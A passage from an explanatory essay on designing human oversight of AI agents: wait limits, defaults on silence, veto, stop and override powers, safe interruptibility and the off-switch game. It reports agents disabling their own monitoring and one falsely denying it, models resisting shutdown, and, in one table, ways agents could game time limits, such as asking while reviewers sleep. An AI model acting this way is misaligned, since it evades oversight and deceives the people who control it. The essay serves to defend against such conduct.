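The signs of these terms vary between the formulas printed in the paper, but this version follows from the definitions.

### A worked example

Suppose one of the release team's agents wants to restart a slow server, and customers suffer more with every minute of delay. An engineer's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. She takes ten minutes to answer on average, and her response times are exponentially distributed, so she is as likely to answer in the next minute after a long silence as after a short one. Waiting t minutes does 0.02t² of harm, which is 0.5 after five minutes, 2 after ten and 8 after twenty. The agent can clear the backlog with a spare server, which resets t to zero at a loss of 0.5.

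| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A: act at once | 6.00 |
| H: wait for the engineer, however long it takes | 6.00 |
| H(10)A: wait ten minutes, then act | 7.47 |
| H(10)DH(10)A: wait ten minutes, reset the clock, wait up to ten more, then act | 7.83 |

Waiting with no time limit is no better than acting at once. The average of t² is 200 for these response times, so the average penalty for waiting is 4, which cancels the engineer's advantage in quality.

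If the agent waits at most ten minutes, she answers in time in 63% of cases, and these contribute 6.00 to the average. In the other 37%, the agent acts after ten minutes, when its decision is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and these cases contribute 1.47.

The reset improves those late cases. The agent has already lost 2 and loses another 0.5 by resetting, but it then restarts a strategy worth 7.47. That leaves 4.97 instead of 4, which raises the overall average to 7.83.

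A reset is worthwhile here if its penalty is below 1.47. If the penalty stays at 0.5, a second and a third reset are worthwhile too, and the expected value rises towards 8.04. An agent that applies the same small penalty to every postponement can therefore keep postponing for as long as nobody answers. Scerri and colleagues prevented this by increasing the penalty for repeated delays of a meeting and ruling out a fourth delay.

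### Where the best limit lies

Waiting a moment longer is worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer, multiplied by the improvement it would bring, exceeds the extra wait cost. If r is the rate at which answers arrive, differentiating the value of H(T)A gives

S(T) × [r × (Q_H − Q_A) − W′(T)],

where W′(T) is the rate at which the wait cost is rising at T. The best limit is where the bracket reaches zero:

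W′(T) = r × (Q_H − Q_A).

In the example, when the limit is T minutes, waiting one more minute increases the loss from waiting by 0.04T and brings a gain of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. These are equal when T = 10, so the best limit is ten minutes.

Under the formula, an agent waits less time for people who answer slowly. The Elves' users took about five minutes to answer at their computers and about an hour on a handheld. With the other numbers from the example, an agent should wait 20 minutes for someone at her desk but only 100 seconds for someone who is out. Each minute spent waiting for the second person does as much harm and is much less likely to bring an answer, so the shorter wait makes sense even though it seems unfair to her.

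A time limit between acting at once and waiting forever doesn't always make sense. If the harm from waiting grew by a steady 0.3 a minute, less than the 0.4 a minute gained by waiting, the agent should wait forever. If the harm grew by a steady 0.5 a minute, the agent should act at once.

These results assume that the engineer's chance of answering in the next minute stays the same however long she has been silent. In practice, a long silence suggests that she isn't there. Suppose she is equally likely to be at her desk, where she answers in five minutes on average, or asleep. At first the chance of an answer is still 10% a minute. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that she is at her desk has dropped to 12%, and the chance of an answer to about 2% a minute. Under these assumptions, the best limit in the example falls from ten minutes to about five.

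### What happened when the Elves planned ahead

Scerri and colleagues rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, a planning method that finds the best action for each situation when outcomes are uncertain. The process covered 2,800 situations for each meeting, which differed in things like the user's location and the time left. Users could also set fixed rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime.

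In the underlying model, the benefit of asking the user first depends on the situation, which is why a single rule had failed. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first and then letting Friday decide was worth 41.9, compared with 14.8 if Friday decided at once and −277 if it waited without limit. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth 14.6, no more than deciding at once. The model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, which makes indefinite waiting look especially bad.

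Ten people used the Elves between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of all meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. With the new method, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes. Their remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

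This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers had no comparison group and were among the users. People also adapted to the agents. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. A later review, *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), lists privacy, office social norms and how much agents should decide alone among the project's main lessons.

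The agents also chose speakers for the group's research presentations, a task that did not need the elaborate planning. Conditions hardly changed between presentations, so three lines of code that asked a human first and then let the agent decide closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the planner did. A fixed limit on waiting is good enough for a decision that comes up in the same form each week.

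The researchers simulated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to see whether the results depended on their office. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable member and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, the best strategy gave that member a short time to decide and then let the agent act. Longer sequences of transfers were useful mainly between these extremes.

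The researchers also varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty is very small, a wrong decision does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very large, Friday can confidently rule out rescheduling. In between, the right choice is less clear and the user's knowledge is more useful. Friday's requests peaked in the same way when the researchers varied the value of colleagues' waiting time. Increasing the penalty for a delay can therefore lead to more interruptions or fewer, depending on the starting penalty.

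### What agents can do while they wait

The Elves planned each decision separately, although Scerri and colleagues point out that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any one of them promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. Each agent needs a fact it doesn't have. It can search for the fact, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the fact. If it finds the fact before the person answers, it withdraws its question.

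An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching while the person is unavailable as long as

q × (η + w/a) > c.

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the time a person spends answering, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that she is available in a given period. If η and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, another search is worthwhile if q is more than 1 in 30. In one example, an agent following this rule gives up after five failed searches. An agent in the release team could ask an engineer whether the payments specialist is reachable tonight and keep searching the shared calendars until the engineer replies.

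Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while the person answers. In one of their examples, a single unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions has the same effect on the person's workload in that example, but it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. The agent that asks the fewest questions is therefore not necessarily handling them best.

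The order in which she answers matters too, and no fixed ranking of questions is always right. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the records contain the answer to an urgent question, and a 10% chance that they contain the answer to a less urgent one. If these are the only two questions, she should answer the urgent one first. If there is also a third that only she can answer, she should start with the less urgent one, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find the answer itself, and she can then move on to the third.

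Wang and colleagues turn this into a scheduling rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The simulations assume that all answers are correct, that the agents know the relevant probabilities, and that the person's availability in one period doesn't depend on their availability in the period before. The last assumption fails when, for example, an engineer goes to sleep and is unavailable for several periods in a row.

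Software can keep one unanswered request from stopping everything else. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the exact action awaiting approval, so that the person approves what will run. The agent does other work in the meantime, and the system resumes the action when approval comes. But the facts behind that action can change overnight, so the release team should repeat its tests before acting on an old approval.

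Waiting can also become circular. An agent might wait for an engineer's answer before running a test, while the engineer waits for the test result before answering. The system in *AutoSwarm* (2026) lets an agent wait only after checking that the recipient of its question can answer without first needing the agent's work.

### When everyone asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and left traffic signals dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the traffic jams.

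KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stood still for two minutes or longer. An emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said at the hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, so even with every operator working, there would be only one for every 43 cars.

Stopping to ask is sensible for a single confused car, but thousands of requests with the same cause slowed the answers just when stopped cars did the most harm. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some stopped cars also blocked others. According to a commentary on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require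 freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't have to request human confirmation. One human decision then replaces thousands of identical requests. It also removes a check at intersections where the cars used to request one, so safety there depends on how well the cars handle them on their own.

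The release team could run into the same problem on a small scale. If a database fault makes thirty requests arrive together and the engineer needs two minutes for each, she won't finish the last one for an hour. The software should combine requests that depend on the same fact. It should also pause the time limits on requests she hasn't reached yet, because her silence can't be taken as agreement or objection.

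### What should happen when nobody answers

The default on silence is what the protocol does when a person hasn't answered by the time limit. The table compares five options. An agent could exploit the option that treats silence as approval, even without bad intentions. If its developers train it to finish tasks quickly, it could learn that requests sent at three in the morning tend to go through.

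| Default on silence | Failure it invites | How an agent could exploit a known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Work stops and wait costs mount | Raise a question just before a deadline to stop a decision it opposes |
| Proceed | The agent's weaker judgement takes effect unchecked | Ask when the person is asleep |
| Proceed reversibly | The way back fails, or nobody checks in time to use it | Split a drastic change into small steps that each look reversible |
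| Pass to another person | The second person knows less about the case | Wait out a strict reviewer to reach a lenient one |
| Act after an objection window | Silence counts as consent although nobody read the notice | Bury the notice among many others |

Blocking is common in recent designs for business software. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), if a request for approval times out, the action is either cancelled or kept on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that pause a long task, email a person and resume once she approves. Blocking suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait. A held request needs an expiry date, because it can otherwise go ahead days later, after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

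Proceeding without an answer makes sense when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the person's or when delay does serious damage. It is a poor default when the decision went to a person because the agent lacked contextual judgement. The agent still lacks that judgement when the time runs out, and the Elves made the mistake of proceeding anyway with the weekly meeting.

Often the agent can do something smaller in the meantime. It might send the update to 1% of customers, or prepare the full release without starting it. Either step keeps the work moving and leaves the main decision to the engineer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models counts checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault, but also warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. A reversible step can satisfy both concerns, as long as someone will be awake to undo it.

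### Objection windows

In an objection window, the agent announces what it will do and when, and goes ahead unless somebody objects. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes actions that an agent delays for a fixed time from those it delays until another party acknowledges them. An objection window is the first type and blocking is the second. If nobody reads the agent's message, the action goes ahead under an objection window but not under blocking.

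An engineer's silence is stronger evidence that a plan is good when she is more likely to have read it. Suppose 10% of the agents' plans are bad, and she objects to 80% of the bad plans she reads and to none of the good ones. If she takes ten minutes on average to read a message, and the times are again exponentially distributed, she has a 95% chance of reading the plan within a 30-minute window. Her silence then lowers the chance that the plan is bad from 10% to 2.6%. If she takes an hour on average, she has only a 39% chance of reading it in that window, and her silence lowers the chance that the plan is bad to 7.1%. If she is asleep, that chance stays at 10%.

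A window should be about three times as long as the human's average reading time and count only the hours when she is on duty. Better still, the software can start counting when she opens the notice. The process is then blocked until she opens it, so the software needs a separate rule for notices that stay unread.

The release team requires at least one engineer to vote in person. Her silence during an objection window doesn't count as a vote, because she may have slept through the notice. Objection windows are better for routine steps before the vote, such as choosing which customers try the update first.

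### Asking a second person

Passing an unanswered question to somebody else keeps the decision with a human. In *AutoSwarm*, a question that times out goes to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original aim, the missing information and the evidence so far. The superior can ask for clarification, reassign the work or revise an outdated dependency, but remains accountable for the overall requirements. The system doesn't treat a missing answer as acceptance.

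Escalation helps less if the second person merely replaces the first. In the slow server example, suppose a second engineer is just as good and just as quick to answer. After ten minutes, waiting another minute for either engineer does at least as much harm as good, so switching from one to the other is no better than letting the agent act. The team benefits from adding the second engineer while the first can still answer.

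| Who the agent asks | Longest wait before the agent acts | Expected value | How often it interrupts the second engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 10 minutes | 7.47 | Never |
| One engineer, then both after ten minutes | 20 minutes | 7.89 | 37% of cases |
| Both engineers from the start | 20 minutes | 9.02 | Always |

Asking both engineers from the start is worthwhile if the penalty for interrupting the second is less than about 1.55 each time. Scerri and colleagues didn't study asking several people at once. These figures also assume the engineers answer independently, but if both are asleep, a second message doesn't help. If each assumes the other will deal with the request, both may answer more slowly than they would alone. The software can reduce that risk by naming one engineer as responsible and withdrawing the question from the other as soon as somebody answers.

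The second engineer also needs the background the first one had. If the first engineer has commented on the request that she is worried about payments, the software should pass on her comment. Otherwise an agent could get around her doubts by waiting for her deadline to pass.

### Keeping agents from gaming the clock

Ordinary code, rather than the agents, can control how long to wait for a human's reply. It can set the time limit according to the kind of decision, count only hours when someone is on duty, and treat a series of related small steps as one request. It can also stop an agent from resetting the clock by rewording its question. This is more useful than hiding the time limit from the agents, which helps little because a sleeping engineer will miss a limit of twenty minutes or two hours.

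The team can also look for patterns in its records. If one agent's requests time out far more often than the others', or cluster at night, someone should find out why. The reason may be innocent. For example, a security agent may find more problems at night because automatic scans run then. Comparing requests of the same kind helps show whether the pattern has an innocent explanation.

### Answers that arrive too late

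A time limit doesn't prove that a silent engineer is gone, because no one in an asynchronous system can tell a slow member from a crashed one. Her answer may arrive a second after the agent has taken back control. If she writes "don't restart" just after the agent has ordered the restart, some servers may follow her and others the agent, which would be a breach of protocol safety caused entirely by the handover.

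To prevent this, the software can number each transfer of control. When the limit expires, the software closes that number in the team's shared record and opens the next one, and the servers accept a decision only if it carries the open number. They will therefore reject the engineer's late answer. The software should still show her answer to the team at once, because she may have spotted something that justifies a new decision to reverse the agent's. It should also tell her that her answer came too late to count, so she doesn't go back to sleep believing she has stopped the restart.

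## Giving humans a veto and a way to stop the agents

An engineer who says "don't restart" a second too late can no longer affect that decision, even though she may be right. She needs a way to intervene after the agents have begun to act. A single "stop everything" button would let her do that, but it doesn't settle what happens to work already done or who may start the agents again.

### Five separate powers

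A veto blocks a decision before it takes effect. A pause halts work for a limited time, and a stop ends it until someone restarts it. An override replaces or reverses a decision others have already made. The fifth power is to change the rules, including who holds the other four.

The release team could assign these powers as follows. The authorized people are the two engineers and their manager.

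| Power | Who holds it | When it lapses | What goes on record | If two people want opposite things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Either engineer | When the team amends the proposal, or after 24 hours | The blocked version and the reason | The veto stands until it lapses or the manager lifts it |
| Pause | Any member, or an automatic monitor | After 30 minutes | Who paused what, and why | The pause runs its full time |
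| Stop | Any authorized person | Only when two authorized people lift it | How far each agent had got | The stop holds |
| Override | Any two authorized people | After an hour, if nobody has carried it out | The old decision, the new one and both signatures | The first one in the shared record counts |
| Changing the rules | All three authorized people together | After a week, if the change is temporary | The old and new wording | The old rules stay |

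A veto gives engineers more power than the rule that every release needs an engineer's vote. Under that rule, one engineer can approve a release that the other opposes, but a veto lets either of them block it. Agents can pause work too, but only once per decision, because a faulty agent that could pause it every half hour would in effect have a permanent veto.

When a pause runs out, the agents should resume only work that can be undone, because a person may not have looked at the problem yet. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra have a stricter default. According to the technology news site TechSpot, a severe alert triggers a pause unless somebody clears it within 30 minutes. OpenAI also describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole series of actions instead of each one separately, and can pause the session and alert the user.

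Agents need a rule for handling conflicting orders that doesn't depend on which message arrives last. Suppose one engineer orders a stop just as two other people lift an earlier one. Some agents receive the stop last and halt, while others receive the restart order last and carry on. To prevent this, the software can number every stop and require each restart order to name the stop it lifts. An order lifting stop 14 then has no effect on stop 15. If that order reaches an agent before stop 14 does, the agent stores it and ignores stop 14 on arrival, so all the agents end up in the same state.

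The servers also use numbers to resolve conflicts between overrides, as they do when an engineer's answer arrives after a handover. If one override has already replaced decision 31 with decision 32, the servers reject a second override of decision 31.

### Following a stop order through the team

Suppose the team votes at six o'clock to release the update. Four minutes later, the first engineer learns that it charges some customers twice, and she orders a stop. By then the five agents are in different situations:

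- The testing agent has committed. It has recorded "release" and begun to install the update.
- The agents for speed and running costs haven't received the order, because their connection has dropped.
- The agent that reads customer complaints has emailed 2,000 customers to announce the update, so it has already acted outside the system.
- The security agent has received the order while changing passwords on the servers.

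The testing agent should stop installing but keep its record. If it changed "release" to "hold" and the two unreachable agents later recorded "release", the stop would violate protocol safety. A stop should therefore suspend the work and leave the decision in place. Going back to the old version requires an override, which creates a new decision with its own number.

The two unreachable agents are harder to handle, because the engineer can't tell whether they have halted, are slow or are still working. The team needs ways to stop them that don't depend on reaching them. One is to have the servers check for a stop order before they carry out any command, so that the order only has to reach the servers. Another is to let agents work only while they hold a two-minute permit, which the software keeps renewing. After a stop order, the software renews no permits, so even an unreachable agent's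 permit expires within two minutes, give or take any error in its clock. But a broken connection also halts the agents when nobody has ordered a stop. Longer permits cause fewer such interruptions but give an unreachable agent more time to do harm.

Commercial systems have gaps of this kind. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains which requests from other companies' software the firm can stop automatically. OpenAI can block further work on some requests but can only send an alert about others, and this monitoring system doesn't cover a third kind. OpenAI also warns that an action may finish before the monitor finds a problem, that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions, and that there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

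Nobody can recall the 2,000 emails, so the team needs a compensating action, which is a new step that reduces the harm from an action it can't reverse. It could send a correction and refund the double charges. But a correction to all 2,000 customers might alarm those who were charged only once, so the agent should list what it has sent and let a person approve the remedy. The servers must let the approved remedy through during the stop, or the stop would also block the refunds.

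Each agent needs a safe state, a condition in which it can halt without doing damage. Simply stopping isn't always safe, as Waymo's stalled taxis in San Francisco showed. If the security agent stops halfway through changing a password, it may lock everyone out of that server. It might reach a safe state by finishing the current server and touching no others. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites a 2023 paper by Carey and Everitt that similarly requires that shutting down an agent cause no harm and that the agent keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down.

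The agents and servers also have to know that the order is real. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, want people to be able to interrupt an agent only in ways that its designers have specified, for example with a digitally signed message. A signature also lets agents pass the order on, so the security agent could forward it to the speed agent over a connection that still works. A faulty agent could fail to forward the order but couldn't alter it. The number on each order prevents anyone from reusing an old one.

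Finally, a stop needs priority over ordinary votes. It should have its own channel so that it doesn't wait behind hundreds of other messages, and it should take effect without a quorum. If a stop needed five votes, the agents that had just voted for the release would decide whether to halt it.

### Why learning agents adapt to being stopped

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. Stopping the program changes its reward, so it may also change what the program learns. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it back in, so it gets no reward. If each trip counts as one step, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors,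 even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

They call an agent safely interruptible if, however people interrupt it, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Some standard methods already have this property. After each step, the method called Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, γ is the weight on the future, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available in the next situation s′. It doesn't matter whether a person then forces the agent to do something else. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which includes forced actions. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes it so.

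The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, which it can't do if people interrupt it every time it reaches a certain situation. So the agent at first obeys an interruption only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as it learns. Because the agent sometimes ignores the stop button, it should be run only in a test environment and kept off a company's live servers.

### When agents learn from one another's interruptions

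The guarantee can fail when several agents learn together, even if each would be safely interruptible alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car is rewarded for speed and penalized slightly for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely despite the penalty.

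Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even when there is snow on the road. Agents in the release team could develop a similar habit. If engineers rarely stop a release that contains an urgent security fix, agents that learn from past releases may start including one in every risky release.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a definition that doesn't depend on finding the best behaviour, since the best action for one agent depends on what the others do. It has two parts. Interruptions must leave the agents able to try every action in every situation again and again, and they must not affect what an agent learns from a given step. Agents that observe joint actions, meaning everything that all the agents did in each step, meet this definition under two conditions:

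- They explore enough, despite the interruptions.
- Their learning rule is neutral, which means that it uses only information that doesn't depend on the interruptions once the situation and everyone's actions are known. Q-learning qualifies.

This works because braking has the same consequences whether Adam or his car does it. Interruptions can still make some situations more common, and so influence which of several stable patterns the agents settle into.

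Independent learners see only their own actions, and for them these conditions aren't enough. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. B currently prefers 1 but picks at random in a fraction ε of steps, and an operator forces it to choose 1 in a fraction θ of steps. When A tries 0, it earns the reward with probability

(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε = 0.2, this is 10% if nobody interrupts B and 5% if the operator interrupts B half the time. A learns that 0 is a worse choice, though only the operator's behaviour has changed.

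The remedy is to tell every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to discard the observations from interrupted steps. In the steps that remain, A's chance of a reward is 10% again. But discarding observations is safe only if the decision to interrupt depends on the situation and the agents' actions, not on how the step turned out. If engineers stopped releases only after seeing payments fail, discarding those cases would leave a record in which payments never fail. The remedy therefore suits drills and planned maintenance better than stops prompted by visible harm.

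These proofs cover agents that keep a table of values for a limited number of situations, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown.

### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent the right goal, so it has nothing to learn from being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead assume that the agent wants to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is, so being switched off is evidence that its plan was bad.

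The agent has three choices. It can act at once without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off, and let π(U) be the chance that she allows an action of value U. The agent's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

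A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then never does worse than the alternatives, and does better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a release is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The table shows an agent's gain from asking an engineer who is equally reliable on good and bad releases.

| How often the engineer is right | Gain if the agent sees a 70% chance that the release is good | Gain if it sees a 95% chance |
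|---|---|---|
| 100% | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| 90% | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| 80% | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −3.5 |

If a wrong release and a wrong veto would do equal harm, an agent that favours the release gains from asking the engineer only if the engineer is right more often than the agent expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, where the car shouldn't give the toddler a stop button.

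Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs and any kind of human error. If p is the chance that the action is good, g its average gain when good and l its average loss when bad, waiting is worth

p × r₁ × g − (1 − p)(1 − r₂) × l,

where r₁ and r₂ are the chances that the person decides correctly about good and bad actions. If a bad release costs 100 instead of 10, an agent that is 95% confident gets 4.5 by acting and 8.05 by asking an engineer who is right 90% of the time. Higher stakes can therefore restore the reason to ask.

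Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent gets the best results when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point makes the agent defer more but achieve less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### Objections to relying on deference

The result holds only for an agent that already tries to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an agent that instead treats its goal as settled. That agent has nothing to learn from a person's intervention, so a veto is only an obstacle to it.

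A person may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that an agent can then do better by not always deferring, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of an operating system, with equal probability. Only the agent knows which version the code fits, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. If they run the code, the payoffs are:

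| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new version, which earns 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, since the worst result of running old-version code is −1.

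But if the agent could tell the person which code it has, she could pick the right answer in all four cases, and they would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the person can make every decision if the agent can communicate everything it has observed. Giving the person only somewhat more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can instead make the best agent defer less. An engineer who decides whether to stop a release therefore needs full access to the agents' evidence.

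Asking must also carry no penalty, as Garber and colleagues note, citing work by Freedman and Gleave. If an interruption carries a penalty of 1, it cancels the gain of 1 in the table from asking an engineer who is right 80% of the time. The original game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

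Some researchers doubt that agents should always obey. *The Veto Variable* cites Milli and colleagues' result that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her orders. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that agents comply with shutdown requests in specified circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different behaviour. That is sensible for the toddler, but an engineer most needs the power to stop agents when they are confident and wrong. If all five agents misread the same log file and see a 95% chance that the release is good, an agent that acts on the higher probability would bypass an engineer who is right 90% of the time. The team should therefore decide in advance whose orders count, and have the servers enforce those orders.

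### Rules for sharing control

Recent designs set rules for when a person takes control, instead of leaving it to the agent's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use a limited amount of human oversight, and doesn't require the agent to be unsure of people's preferences. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, propose a rule based on how differently a person and an AI have acted in similar situations:

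1. The person and the AI each propose an action.
2. The software compares how often each has chosen every action in that situation. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical habits to 1 for habits with nothing in common.
3. Two thresholds divide this range into agreement, disagreement and a zone in between, where a separate rule for the situation decides who acts. The person keeps final authority.
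4. The AI shifts its habits towards whatever action was carried out.

If the engineer has held half of all updates of some kind and the agents have held a tenth, the divergence is about 0.15. Because the divergence compares past habits, it can miss a disagreement about tonight's release. If both sides have held a tenth of past updates, the divergence is 0, even when the engineer has a good reason to hold this one. A team could use the rule for routine work, but the engineer would still need a veto that works at any divergence.

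Alternating control can also make a group repeat the same choices. Suppose the engineer prefers a full release to a partial one and a partial one to holding, while the agents prefer the reverse. She replaces "hold" with a partial release and then with a full one, and the agents change that back to "hold". Each side's preferences are consistent, but the sequence can repeat forever. Agents in the release team can't override, which prevents this loop, but two pairs of people could create another. The team could end it by allowing only one override per decision in an evening, after which the manager decides.

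### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

An agent can disable a safeguard without meaning to resist anyone. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

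These cases show why changing the rules should be a separate power, though they are too few to show how common the problem is. An instruction to repair or copy a program shouldn't also authorize an agent to change who can stop it. The release team can keep the stop mechanism on a system that the agents can't edit, and accept changes to the mechanism only with the three required signatures. Since one agent's report was false, the team should also test the mechanism directly. In a drill, an engineer orders a stop without warning and measures how long the last agent takes to halt.

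### How broad the powers should be

People who hold a veto make mistakes too. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed releases are bad, and each engineer would block 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. If their errors are independent, the results depend on who can block a release.

| Who can block | Bad releases blocked, out of 10 | Good releases blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 8.0 | 9.0 |
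| Either of two engineers | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Two engineers, only together | 6.4 | 0.9 |

Giving the second engineer her own veto blocks 1.6 more bad releases but also 8.1 more good ones. This second veto is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about five times as much harm as holding a good one. That is plausible for an update that deletes customer records, but not for one that rewords an error message. The team could therefore limit separate vetoes to decisions that are hard to undo.

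Capture is a second danger. Someone may steal an engineer's account or pressure her, or she may use her power for her own ends. If each of the three authorized people independently has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 3%, and the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. A thief with one account could stop the service but couldn't force through a malicious update. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out a subtler risk, that a malicious Adam could use his interruptions to teach Bob's car dangerous habits.

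The main argument against requiring more signatures is delay. If each person is available 80% of the time, as in the quorum calculations, at least one of the three can order a stop 99.2% of the time, but two are available for an override only about 90% of the time. Waiting for a second person is acceptable when the agents are already in a safe state, but not when they are still, for example, charging customers twice.

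The engineers' powers should be broad because engineers can judge each case in context, while a list of permitted grounds for a veto would leave out cases that nobody foresaw. An engineer should be able to stop the agents on her own and for any reason. She should have less power to choose what happens instead, because if she can veto every version except her own, she has in effect taken the decision away from the other six members. The manager can limit this by lifting a veto. The record also limits it, because it would show if she had blocked four versions in a row without naming a new fact.

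## A working case: Community Notes on X

Unlike the imaginary release team, the mixed group behind Community Notes makes real decisions every day, and it is much larger. In this programme on the social network X, volunteers add short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. The programme began in January 2021, and X admitted the first AI account as a writer in September 2025, but people still decide which notes appear. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check how well this division of labour works.

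### From a flagged post to a visible note

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the protocol from the inside, since they work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI. It has five steps:

1. Flag. Users request a note on a post, or cast doubt on it indirectly, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true. X puts these posts into feeds for AI writers. Human writers can pick any post at any time.
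2. Write. People and AI accounts submit notes to the same pool. X requires notes from AI accounts to fit into 280 characters and link to a source.
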